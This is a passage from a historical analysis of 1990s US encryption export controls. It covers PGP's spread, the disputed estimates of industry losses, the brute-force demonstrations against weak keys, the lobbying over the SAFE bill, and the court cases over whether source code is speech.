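Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their e-mail and files. He released it for free in June 1991, while the Senate was considering a bill that he feared would force makers of encryption to give the government access. An acquaintance posted copies to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with readers in many countries, and the program soon spread abroad. It did so without foreign sales or a shipment that officials could have stopped.

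The first version of PGP used a cipher of Zimmermann's own design, which turned out to be weak. Volunteers in several countries helped him write a second version, which used IDEA, a Swiss algorithm with a 128-bit key. Programmers outside the United States released it in September 1992, so it entered the country as an import, which American law allowed. By June 1993 the Software Publishers Association was telling officials that PGP was free, legal throughout Europe and available around the world.

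The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether the release had broken the law against exporting munitions without a licence. Zimmermann had not sent the program to a foreigner himself, so prosecutors would have had to argue that posting it where foreigners could read it was an export, and that he was responsible for the posting. He spoke publicly during the investigation, and *Export Controls on Mass Market Software* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1993), the record of the hearing at which Walker testified, lists a statement from him.

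In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book, printed so that a scanner could read it easily. Anyone abroad who bought the book could turn it back into a working program. The rule of December 1996 controlled source code on a diskette but not in print, so this route stayed legal. The following year Zimmermann's company printed the code of a newer version, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages, corrected the errors and released the program legally. The controls on diskettes made the volunteers do many hours of tedious work but did not keep the program from spreading abroad.

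Federal prosecutors in California closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. They may have thought the evidence too thin, feared a ruling that the licensing rules violated free speech, or seen no point in punishing a release that nobody could reverse. The case is therefore weak evidence about why the controls ended, and officials later described PGP as a minor matter. The case is much better evidence about what the controls could do, because the program kept spreading and improving during the three years that Zimmermann faced possible prison.

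### Code without a manufacturer

The export rules depended on a manufacturer that officials could hold responsible, and open-source projects had none. Each person who downloads the code has everything needed to continue the project, and a government can order only people under its authority to stop. Nobody could recall PGP after its release in June 1991, much as nobody can now recall an AI model whose weights are public.

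Schneier and colleagues describe the later case of TrueCrypt, a popular disk encryption program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. At least three successors, in France, Germany and Tanzania, continued from its code, and 182 projects on GitHub contained copies of it, though some may have been only archives. A government order to the developers to stop would not have ended TrueCrypt, since their own decision to stop did not. Companies can also move abroad, as Silent Circle, which sells encrypted communications, did in 2014 when it moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

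The American government could restrict its own citizens' part in such projects. Under the 1996 rules, they needed a licence to give foreigners technical help, including training, in developing encryption abroad. An American programmer could freely download a foreign program but might need permission to help its authors improve it. The restriction could keep American experts out of a foreign project without stopping it, and it gave groups that wanted to share encryption code a reason to work outside the United States.

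But open source accounts for only part of the foreign supply that Hoffman and colleagues found in 1999. The competitors they profiled were companies with offices, shareholders and large customers, and their own governments could regulate them. Some seem to have adjusted their products to export limits. Check Point, an Israeli firm that led the world market for firewalls, sold strong encryption but also offered a 48-bit algorithm that Hoffman and colleagues call "exportable". In 2016, 34 per cent of the foreign products were open source and 44 per cent were free. Further agreements with other governments could have restricted Check Point but not a project like PGP, so in 1999 the larger danger to the controls from open source was still to come.

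### The government's yearly judgement

In its yearly reports from 1999 to 2001, the Commerce Department found that the encryption controls had achieved their purpose, partly because of how it stated that purpose. In all three reports, the purpose was to restrict exports of commercial encryption that would harm American interests. A licence requirement that stops an American sale achieves this even if the customer then buys the same thing in Switzerland. Officials' reasons for the finding are more useful, because they had to change as foreign supply grew.

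When the Bureau of Export Administration disputed claims about the foreign supply in 1999, it used the industry's own survey, comparing the 656 foreign products of 1997 with the 963 American ones. It was confident about enforcement because it expected other countries, which controlled the same goods, to help catch violators.

By early 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration had dropped that rebuttal. It now argued that the controls could work because few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, and those countries generally shared American concerns. If so, foreign supply was harmless as long as foreign governments cooperated. But they were cooperating less by then, as the French decision of January 1999 and the European plans for freer trade had shown.

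A year later this argument had weakened too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) conceded that the number of capable countries was growing, though mostly among friendly ones, and relied instead on the point that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. It restored the heading on enforcement, which was missing in 2000, but did not find that enforcement was effective. It said some transactions were difficult to detect because other products often contained encryption and software could cross borders over the internet. Sales of valuable encryption still left a commercial trail that investigators could follow, and proprietary products were easier to control than open-source ones. The report also mentioned, without disputing it, a letter from BMC Engineering arguing that the control was unenforceable for internet sales because a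 seller could not verify who the buyer was.

This was the frankest of the three reports, but it appeared a year after the controls had loosened, when officials had less to defend, so it cannot show what they believed in September 1999. Their testimony before the reversal is better evidence. *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002) records a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 10 June 1999, the day the George Washington University survey came out. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the senators that 128-bit encryption was available abroad and, if not yet widely available, soon would be. He said that probably no policy could be "air-tight", and that a determined terrorist could find a way around this one. Asked how many cases the department had brought over illegal encryption exports, he guessed that the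 number was in single digits. So few cases could mean that firms obeyed the rules or that investigators rarely caught those who did not.

Reinsch did not think these concessions settled the matter. If foreign availability were enough to end a control, he argued, the government would also have to stop controlling machine tools, biotoxins and the ingredients of chemical weapons, since the United States had a monopoly on almost none of them. In terms of the earlier inequality, he was saying that a low *s* alone does not justify dropping a control, because *H* also matters. His argument is sound, but it depends on an estimate of how much harm the leaky control still prevents, and he offered none in public.

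### Available, but how widely used?

The surveys could not supply that estimate either, because they recorded what people could get, not what they used. The *New York Times* article on the 1999 survey, which the committee reprinted, pointed out that the survey contained no evidence of use. Hoffman answered with a computer magazine from a French newsstand that came with a CD-ROM containing PGP and a disk-encryption program called Scramdisk. The magazine showed that people in France could get strong encryption at a newsstand, but not how many buyers installed the programs, or how many of those had anyone to exchange encrypted messages with.

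Officials said that few people used the foreign products. Reinsch told the senators that use was well below what the number of products suggested. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, added that foreign products were often less widely used than reported, less secure than advertised and harder to use. She also testified that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. Both officials were defending the export controls, and McNamara offered further details only in a classified briefing, but industry had no usage figures to contradict them.

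PGP shows why encryption software could be widely available but little used. The Software Publishers Association called it "trivial to install, and simple to use". But its users had to create keys, protect the secret ones, get other people's public keys and decide whether to trust them, and both people in a conversation needed the program. In the late 1990s the computer scientists Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people ninety minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP 5.0, a version with a graphical interface. Most failed, and three sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. These people were trying to encrypt, whereas people with no particular interest in secrecy would encrypt only if their software did it automatically.

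Most of that software was American. Walker put the American share of the world market for packaged software at 75 per cent, so the limits on American firms largely determined what the world's computers did by default. Export versions of American web browsers, for example, were limited to 40-bit encryption. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold WebSecure, which got around this limit by routing traffic through Baltimore's own programs with 128-bit keys. Brokat, a German company, built its business on similar software for banks. A bank's customers could then get strong encryption when they dealt with the bank, but the same browser went back to 40 bits on sites whose owners had not bought such software. The add-ons weakened the controls and cost American firms business, but the need for them shows that the limits on the ordinary product were working.

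McNamara said that one terrorist with strong encryption did not concern the NSA much, because the agency could find an individual solution to an individual problem. But she said that "ubiquitous" use of encryption around the world would damage its work. Diffie and Landau, on the other side of the dispute, gave the same account of the NSA's interests the following year. McNamara's argument depended on the share of the world's traffic that was encrypted, which no survey measured.

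The counts also cannot show what would have happened without the controls. Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed that restricting exports of encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world", but nobody knows how many products there would have been otherwise. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign suppliers. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." The controls helped such companies find customers, but also kept strong encryption out of the American software that far more people used. The number of foreign products could therefore have risen even if the controls reduced the use of encryption worldwide.

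The totals still mattered in Congress. At the June hearing, Senator John Kerry, who had favoured a cautious approach, read them into the record while announcing that he had changed his mind. He was already a sponsor of the bill to loosen the controls, so the survey can only have given him a reason for a decision he had made before it came out.

### Which controls had failed by 1999

The controls had failed against determined users by 1993 at the latest. Walker's team could order DES products from four countries that year, and anyone could download PGP. Reinsch conceded as much in 1999, when he said the policy could never guarantee that it would stop a committed terrorist.

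Foreign governments restrained some of their own suppliers. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that all the major producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent. But these controls were too loose to keep strong products from commercial customers. Data Fellows, a Finnish firm whose products used keys of 128 bits and more, had customers in over 100 countries. None of these governments could control free software once it was online.

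The surveys have no bearing on whether the rules could survive in court. The PGP investigation might have tested that, but it ended without a ruling, leaving the question to lawsuits that other cryptographers brought against the government.

The limits on mass-market products, by contrast, still determined the default encryption in most people's software, although some users got around them with add-ons or pirated copies of strong American software. American firms obeyed the limits until the government lifted them. Any explanation of the reversal that relies on the spread of code has to account for why officials gave up their most effective remaining control in January 2000, along with those that had stopped working.

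## Estimates of lost sales and the record of lobbying

American firms most wanted to end the limits on mass-market software, which still worked in 1999. They said the limits cost them billions of dollars in sales. If so, the controls could fail the test of *s* × *H* > *C* even where they worked, because *C* had grown too large. But the best-known estimates relied on loose assumptions and counted far more than lost sales of encryption.

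### What the estimates counted

The largest early figure, $60 billion, came from a study paid for by the members of the Computer Systems Policy Project, a coalition of the chief executives of about a dozen computer companies, including IBM and AT&T. According to a newspaper brief reposted in DRG (1996), *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, the study predicted that American companies would lose up to 30 per cent of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, gives a range of $30 billion to $60 billion and describes the money as "at stake", a weaker claim than a loss. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, supported the administration's key-recovery policy.

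The $60 billion figure covers whole computer systems, so it assumes that many customers who could not get strong encryption would buy everything from someone else. That could happen, but 30 per cent is a large share of sales to lose this way. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) puts exports at 50 to 60 per cent of American computer firms' revenue. The controls did not bar domestic sales, so if the $200 billion meant all sales by American firms, a $60 billion loss would be at least half of what they sold abroad. Futplex (1996), in *A little skepticism over $60 billion*, quoted another subscriber to the Cypherpunks list who doubted that purchasing agents would turn down IBM mainframes and Windows for lack of encryption.

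The meaning of the $60 billion figure then changed as people repeated it. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* gave it as the possible loss to "domestic encryption manufacturers". FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, which argued against the controls, put the whole domestic market for encryption products at a little over $1 billion.

In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the administration's encryption policy would cost the economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimate included lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that companies missed by not moving work onto the internet, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy. The main author, Erik Olbeter, claimed that this was the first systematic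 calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry, as Gillogly (1998) reports in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. Neither Gillogly nor McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, says who paid for the study.

The estimate averages between $7 billion and $19 billion a year over five years. Unless foreign demand for encryption was many times the size of the American market, most of that must have come from the indirect items. To estimate those, the institute had to judge how many companies stayed off the internet because they distrusted its security, and how many would have started using it if exporters could sell longer keys. Companies had other reasons to hesitate, and American ones could already buy strong encryption at home, so slightly different assumptions could change the total by billions.

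The institute said that adding a key-escrow system would raise the maximum loss to $140 billion, an increase of $44 billion over five years, or nearly $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that required key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. If both estimates covered the same costs, the institute's was more than four times the top of the official range.

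The administration set up the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption in 1997, with about 25 members drawn from exporters and the agencies that ran the controls. Its 1998 report called the commercial effect "palpable", according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the key-escrow policy based partly on interviews. The subcommittee found that business customers had encryption on their checklists and that its absence could end a deal. It also found that many American software firms were arranging for foreign partners to add foreign encryption to American programs.

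These partnerships make the larger estimates harder to believe. A firm that finds a Swiss partner keeps the sale of its program and loses only the encryption business, which Denning put at 1 to 3 per cent of all software sales. But the partnerships helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies build up skills, which the subcommittee counted as a harm, and customers still got strong encryption. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Phil Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version of PGP from the published book. A Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. Opponents of the controls cited the arrangement as proof that the controls were futile.

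The government's own figures were much smaller than the industry's, though they measured different things. Officials denied encryption licences worth $13 million in fiscal 1999, but that total leaves out sales that firms never attempted. A National Research Council panel thought in 1996 that the cost was too poorly defined to estimate with confidence. Denning reports that the panel gave only a minimum size for the affected market, which was far below the industry's figures. Lost sales also differ from the loss to the economy, because the people and equipment that would have made the product do other work. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the true cost is the lost gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales.

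| Source of the figure | What it covers | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of computer systems at stake in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute | Lost encryption sales, slower growth, missed savings and indirect effects | $7–19 billion |
| Congressional Research Service | Lost gains from trade caused by all American export controls | $0.5–14 billion |
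| Congressional Budget Office | Cost to consumers of required key escrow | $0.2–2 billion |
| Bureau of Export Administration | Encryption licences denied in fiscal 1999 | $0.013 billion |

The institute's upper figure for encryption alone is higher than the top of the range for all controlled products together, partly because it includes long-run effects on growth, which economists find much harder to measure. The American software industry was also doing well under the controls. According to an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, it was growing two and a half times as fast as other industrial sectors, though it had won little of the world's encryption market. The firms' better argument was about future demand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had found that 17 per cent of companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995 and projected 60 per cent by 2000.

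Few people in government tested these claims. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's argument that foreigners would refuse products with key escrow, though he was not talking about the dollar figures. He thought a company could perhaps have sold such a product in Turkey with the keys held there, subject to Turkish courts, but no company wanted to try. He added that the NSA could not contradict industry because nobody relied on it for market studies. Baker had been on the losing side, but the range of the estimates supports him. The firms' losses were probably real and growing, but nobody had shown that they were anywhere near $60 billion.

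### Weak keys as a cost to customers

The controls also harmed customers who bought the export versions. The 40-bit limit of 1992 applied to ordinary products until the end of 1996, so the encryption protected them less every year as computers got faster. RSA Data Security, which led the campaign against the controls with Microsoft, publicised the problem in January 1997 by offering cash prizes for breaking keys: $1,000 for 40 bits, $5,000 for 48 and $10,000 for 56.

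| Key length | Date | Who broke it, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1995 | Damien Doligez, a student in France, with 120 workstations and a few supercomputers | 8 days |
| 40 bits | January 1997 | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, with 250 computers | 3.5 hours |
| 48 bits | Early 1997 | Germano Caronni, a student in Switzerland, with more than 3,500 computers on the internet | 13 days |
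| 56 bits (DES) | July 1998 | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with one machine that cost less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| 56 bits (DES) | January 1999 | The same machine, with nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet | 22 hours 15 minutes |

The Congressional Research Service merges the last two events into one and dates it to July 1998. Goldberg was somewhat lucky to find the right key about a third of the way through the 1.1 trillion possible keys. His computers tested 100 billion keys an hour, so trying them all would have taken 11 hours.

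The 1998 machine mattered most for policy because it contradicted an official estimate. The NSA had estimated that a $30 million Cray supercomputer would take a year and 87.5 days to find a 56-bit key. The foundation's machine found one in about a two-hundredth of the time, at less than a hundredth of the cost. The NSA's figure was for a general-purpose computer, while the foundation had built chips that only tested keys. Cryptographers had warned about such machines for years. In 1993 Michael Wiener designed one that would cost $1 million and take 3.5 hours, though nobody built it. In 1996 seven cryptographers calculated that an attacker with $10,000 worth of off-the-shelf chips could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes, and they recommended keys of at least 75 to 90 bits.

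These were all demonstrations, and none shows that thieves were robbing customers this way. Each search exposed only the traffic protected by one key, and in 1995 eight days of work to get one person's credit card number would hardly have been worthwhile. Much of the internet was not encrypted at all, and in December 1996 only about a tenth of public websites offered encrypted connections. Firms also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the export rules. Shortly after Doligez's success, Goldberg and David Wagner found they could work out the keys of Netscape's browser in under a minute because the program did not choose them randomly enough.

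Still, the demonstrations made the government's concessions less valuable. When Gore dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products two months after the foundation's success, industry groups welcomed the change but pointed out that 56-bit encryption was already broken. The concession would have pleased them in 1993, but now it satisfied nobody for long. This part of *C* rose because cheaper computers made a fixed key length weaker, regardless of foreign competition or where the customer lived.

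### How the industry lobbied

According to Jarvis and Martin, RSA and Microsoft became partners in 1991, and soon afterwards Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA, spent a day with Bill Gates planning how to get the encryption export controls overturned. Gates directed him to lobbyists with access to Clinton's circle. By the mid-1990s Bidzos was also using the lobbyists of the many companies that licensed RSA's software. Microsoft worked mainly through trade associations that it dominated, and it supported civil liberties groups that opposed the controls for different reasons.

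The bargain of October 1996 temporarily split this opposition. Eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and 48 had joined by the end of January 1997. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which had produced the $60 billion figure, praised the progress on export controls and supported the administration's decision to encourage voluntary key recovery. Trusted Information Systems, which kept the survey of foreign encryption products, also joined the alliance and was one of the first three companies to get licences to export strong encryption. Firms that claimed heavy losses were evidently willing to accept key recovery, at least formally, in return for sales.

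The truce ended within months. In *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate* (1997), Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the Brookings Institution, explains that some early supporters withdrew their support when they saw the details, particularly the government's wish to review their confidential business plans every few months before renewing permission to export. The government had designed these reviews to make sure that companies kept their promises. Flamm favoured a compromise with some form of lawful access, but he thought the licensing process intolerably opaque.

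In September 1997 the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate panel that he wanted manufacturers to build key recovery into encryption products sold inside the United States. Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy, but the House Intelligence Committee approved a similar requirement. Firms that had been defending foreign sales now had reason to fear for their home market too.

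More than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy in March 1998, and it campaigned against export controls and mandatory key recovery. Its members included Microsoft and America Online, as well as the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America, whose membership made the group harder to dismiss as a software lobby. Some firms still sought a compromise, and in July 1998 a group of them proposed a "private doorbell" that would capture data for the police before a network encrypted it.

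Officials were losing confidence at the same time. In the spring of 1998, Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed.

### The SAFE bill and the September announcement

Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia reintroduced the SAFE bill on 25 February 1999, after it stalled in an earlier Congress. The Judiciary Committee reported it in April, the Commerce Committee on 2 July, and the International Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees on 23 July. It had 257 co-sponsors, well over half of the House, including most of the leaders of both parties.

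Five committees passed the bill, but in conflicting versions. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations versions would have loosened the controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have given the President more power over exports. The Commerce version would also have made it a crime to refuse a court order to decrypt data, which alarmed privacy groups. The House Rules Committee would have had to choose among these texts or combine them before a vote.

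The Senate was also moving toward looser controls. In 1997 John McCain, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had sponsored a bill close to the administration's position. But in April 1999 he introduced the PROTECT Act, which would have immediately freed products with keys of up to 64 bits from the controls. It would also have allowed exports of stronger products to specified kinds of buyer, such as publicly traded companies, and to any buyer once comparable foreign products were generally available. His committee approved the bill on 23 June.

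The administration opposed both bills, and Clinton threatened to veto SAFE. The main reason to doubt that SAFE forced the reversal is that opponents in the Senate could easily have blocked it by filibuster, and Clinton could have vetoed whatever got through, as McCullagh (1999) argued the next day in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*. A filibuster needed only 41 senators. If all 435 members voted, the House would have needed 290 votes to override a veto, 33 more than the number of co-sponsors. Some co-sponsors might also not have supported a committee's version, since they had signed Goodlatte's original text.

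But the bill could have hurt the administration without becoming law. A large House majority would have obliged Clinton to veto a measure that the leaders of both parties supported, while Gore was campaigning to succeed him. Gore had announced the 1996 and 1998 policies himself, so the technology companies he was courting would have blamed him too. Reason's *Rendering Unto CESA* calls industry pressure "perhaps the biggest reason" for the change and links it to Gore's campaign. McCullagh noted that Gore happened to be in Silicon Valley around the time of the White House press conference, but added that technology executives cared more about liability for the year 2000 computer bug and about internet taxes. The evidence for Gore's influence is his motive and the timing, which make it plausible but do not show that he asked for the change.

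The powers the government kept in January 2000 are better evidence of how the bill mattered. The NSA opposed any law that did not require companies to tell the government what encryption they were exporting and to whom. The review and reporting duties in the new rule gave the agency much of that information, and a later administration could change the rule without a vote in Congress. If Clinton had fought the bill and lost, or signed a compromise, he might have lost those powers for good. The administration gave up the limits on key length first, which removed the main reason to legislate. Neither bill went any further, although privacy groups still wanted Congress to write the new freedom into law.

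The SAFE bill was also still pending when companies and privacy groups got the draft rule widened before January. Jerry Berman, the director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought Congress would pass it if the administration did not follow through. The industry association CCIA (2000) said the bill had "provided the impetus" for the new policy. CCIA had lobbied for the bill and had an interest in crediting it, but its account fits the text of the rule. The account could hold even if Congress lacked the votes to override a veto, as long as the administration preferred to set its own terms.

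However, the bill cannot explain every concession. The administration relaxed the rules in September 1998, when the previous version of the bill had been stuck in the Rules Committee for about a year.

### Whether industry pressure was a separate cause

Much of the industry's case depended on the availability of foreign encryption, as in the example of the Frankfurt bank. When Senator Kerry changed his mind in June 1999, he cited the foreign supply of encryption and its effect on the American software industry's position.

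Foreign supply also gave the industry a security argument that might persuade officials who did not care about Microsoft's revenue. Flamm argued that intelligence agencies would find a market full of American and allied products easier to understand than one full of unfamiliar ones, so each sale lost to a foreign firm could also reduce the NSA's access.

But foreign availability alone had not persuaded the government to drop the controls. Foreign DES products were on sale by 1993, and the controls stayed in place for another six years. By 1999 the companies were larger and better organised, electronic commerce had made encryption matter to banks and shops, and students had shown that the permitted keys were weak.

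Some of the burdens on the industry would have existed even without foreign competitors. American firms would still have had to build two versions of a product or weaken the only one, and submit their plans for review. Their customers would still have relied on keys that a student could break. The administration might have allowed longer keys in response to those complaints, as it did in 1996, but the complaints would not have defeated key recovery, which allowed keys of any length. The industry's strongest argument against key recovery was that foreigners would buy from someone else. Without foreign sellers, the administration could have insisted on key recovery much longer.

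Industry pressure therefore mattered mainly because it turned foreign supply into a political problem, and to a lesser extent because of the weak keys and paperwork that the controls imposed. The pressure did not depend on accurate figures. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology at the time, told Jarvis and Martin that the industry's claim about foreign customers became "almost immovable" whether or not it was true.

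## Court rulings on code as speech

While companies lobbied Congress and the White House, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged the controls in court. Each wanted to publish encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from requiring a licence first. By September 1999, when the administration announced its reversal, judges had ruled for Bernstein and against the other two.

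Free speech protections had constrained the government before any of these cases. After academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, Diffie and Landau write, officials sought power over it like the power the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy, where information counted as secret from the moment anyone produced it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Officials then turned to cryptography in products, which export controls could reach. Source code was a hard case because it was both a way to publish research and most of a working product.

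### Karn's diskette

In February 1994 Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department answered within three weeks that it did not control the export of the book, which had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department classed the diskette as a munition, and after two appeals an assistant secretary confirmed the decision in June 1995 (State Department (1995)).

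Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List, which left only the constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, and then considered the government's reason for restricting it. Officials wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages, and did not object to any idea the code expressed. Courts judge restrictions of this kind by a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The government must have an important interest, and the restriction must go no further than that interest requires.

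Karn argued that the algorithms were either already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey refused to weigh this argument because he saw it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy presented as a factual dispute. He also declined to examine how much the export would harm national security. Under his reasoning, a court would not strike down the controls for failing to keep encryption from spreading abroad.

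Karn appealed, but the government moved encryption to the Commerce list, which changed the rules he was challenging, and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997. The Commerce Department then also refused to let him export the diskette. In 1998, four years after his first request, his lawyers were still making the First Amendment argument in a brief to the district court (Venable, 1998).

### Bernstein's four pages

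Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a point about the export rules. Officials controlled the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which convert any input into a short scrambled string that nobody can practically reverse. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system from such a function. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

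Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper about Snuffle, its source code, and a set of instructions in English. The department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped its claim to the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the Munitions List licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. By then the President had already ordered the transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules too. Patel struck those down in August 1997, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. The government persuaded the courts to suspend her order while it appealed.

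The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court decided *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by a 2–1 vote on 6 May 1999, and Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

Fletcher first had to decide whether source code was expression. She found that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method more exactly than ordinary English can. The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe, could control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until another program, a compiler, translates it. She also thought the government's argument would justify too much, since computers would soon obey spoken commands and that would not entitle the government to license speech.

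Fletcher then tested the licensing scheme against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The Supreme Court had allowed some licensing of speech there if the censor decided within a short fixed time and a court could promptly review the decision. *Freedman* also required the censor to go to court and prove its case, but Fletcher did not need to decide whether that applied. Commerce officials had 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not then go to court. Officials could refuse anything they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard so loose that a court would have had little to review. Because the government could block publication indefinitely, Fletcher concluded that the scheme was an unconstitutional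 prior restraint.

Bernstein's victory was narrower than his supporters had hoped. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeroes that a computer runs directly. The question it left open is close to the later one about AI model weights. The judges also objected to how the licence worked, so a licence with clear criteria, deadlines and court review might have survived. But such a licence would have been a problem for the administration, because officials would have had to defend their refusals before judges, and Clinton's 1996 order had declared the facts about foreign supply too sensitive for judicial review.

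The remedy covered more than source code, which was the focus of the court's reasoning. Patel had declared the rules invalid for encryption devices and technology as well as software, though her injunction protected only what Bernstein himself published. The government asked the appeals court to narrow the declaration. The judges accepted that Commerce would have controlled finished products even if it could not license source code, but they declined to edit the regulations line by line and left the whole declaration standing. Commerce could have done the editing itself, since in 1996 it had issued a complete new set of encryption rules 45 days after the President's order.

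### Junger's website, and a victory that probably never happened

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs he had written on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but he needed a licence to export an electronic version containing controlled software. He never applied for one because he argued that the government could not require it.

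Jarvis and Martin write that Judge Nugent granted Junger a preliminary injunction in late 1996 and found the Munitions List rules an unconstitutional prior restraint. The later opinions in Junger's case make this very unlikely. In *Junger v. Daley*, Judge James Gwin (1998) called the question new in the Sixth Circuit, the appeals region that includes Ohio, and knew of only two other courts that had addressed it. Those courts had reached opposite results, which fits the Karn and Bernstein rulings. Gwin would hardly have overlooked an injunction that a colleague in the same district had granted in the same lawsuit, and the appeals court's history of the case does not mention one either. The language that Jarvis and Martin quote may come from a draft order that Junger's lawyers wrote for Nugent to sign, but this is only a guess.

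In July 1998 Gwin ruled against Junger. He accepted that programmers sometimes exchange ideas in source code, but thought nearly everyone who received encryption code wanted it for what it did. He wrote that source code does a job itself, like a circuit in a telephone, whereas a recipe tells a cook what to do. He therefore found that exporting encryption code was not protected speech, and that the controls would pass the *O'Brien* test even if it were. Like Richey, he did not think foreign supply mattered much, because even if some strong programs were available abroad, the government could still try to limit their future spread, especially that of products with 128-bit keys.

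Gwin also relied on the exemption for print, because it left researchers another way to communicate. The same exemption had weakened the controls by letting volunteers in Europe rebuild PGP from a printed book. In 1996 officials reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan, but using that power would have damaged their best evidence that they were not restricting ideas.

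The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin in April 2000, three months after the new export rules appeared. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The code's function did not remove its protection, but a court should consider that function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Martin returned the case to the district court without doing that weighing, and the district court first had to decide whether Junger could challenge the amended rules.

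| Date | Court | Was source code protected speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | District court, Washington (Karn) | Assumed, not decided | Control upheld |
| April and December 1996 | District court, California (Bernstein) | Yes | Munitions List licence struck down |
| August 1997 | Same court (Bernstein) | Yes | Commerce licence struck down; order suspended during the appeal |
| July 1998 | District court, Ohio (Junger) | No | Control upheld |
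| May 1999 | Ninth Circuit (Bernstein) | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Commerce licence struck down, two judges to one; opinion withdrawn in September |
| April 2000 | Sixth Circuit (Junger) | Yes | Returned to the district court under the new rules |

### Whether the rulings forced the change

The administration announced its reversal four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit. A week after the ruling, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that it would make the administration and Congress rethink their whole approach if it remained the law, but called that "a huge 'if'". The government asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. On 30 September, two weeks after the White House announcement, Chief Judge Hug (1999) granted the request and withdrew the May opinion. The January rule changed the regulations before the rehearing could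 take place, and in April 2000 the court sent Bernstein's case back to the district court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. He amended his complaint to argue that the new rules were still too burdensome, and was still litigating in 2003. The Supreme Court never ruled on any of the three cases, although one of the two judges in the May majority had suggested that it should.

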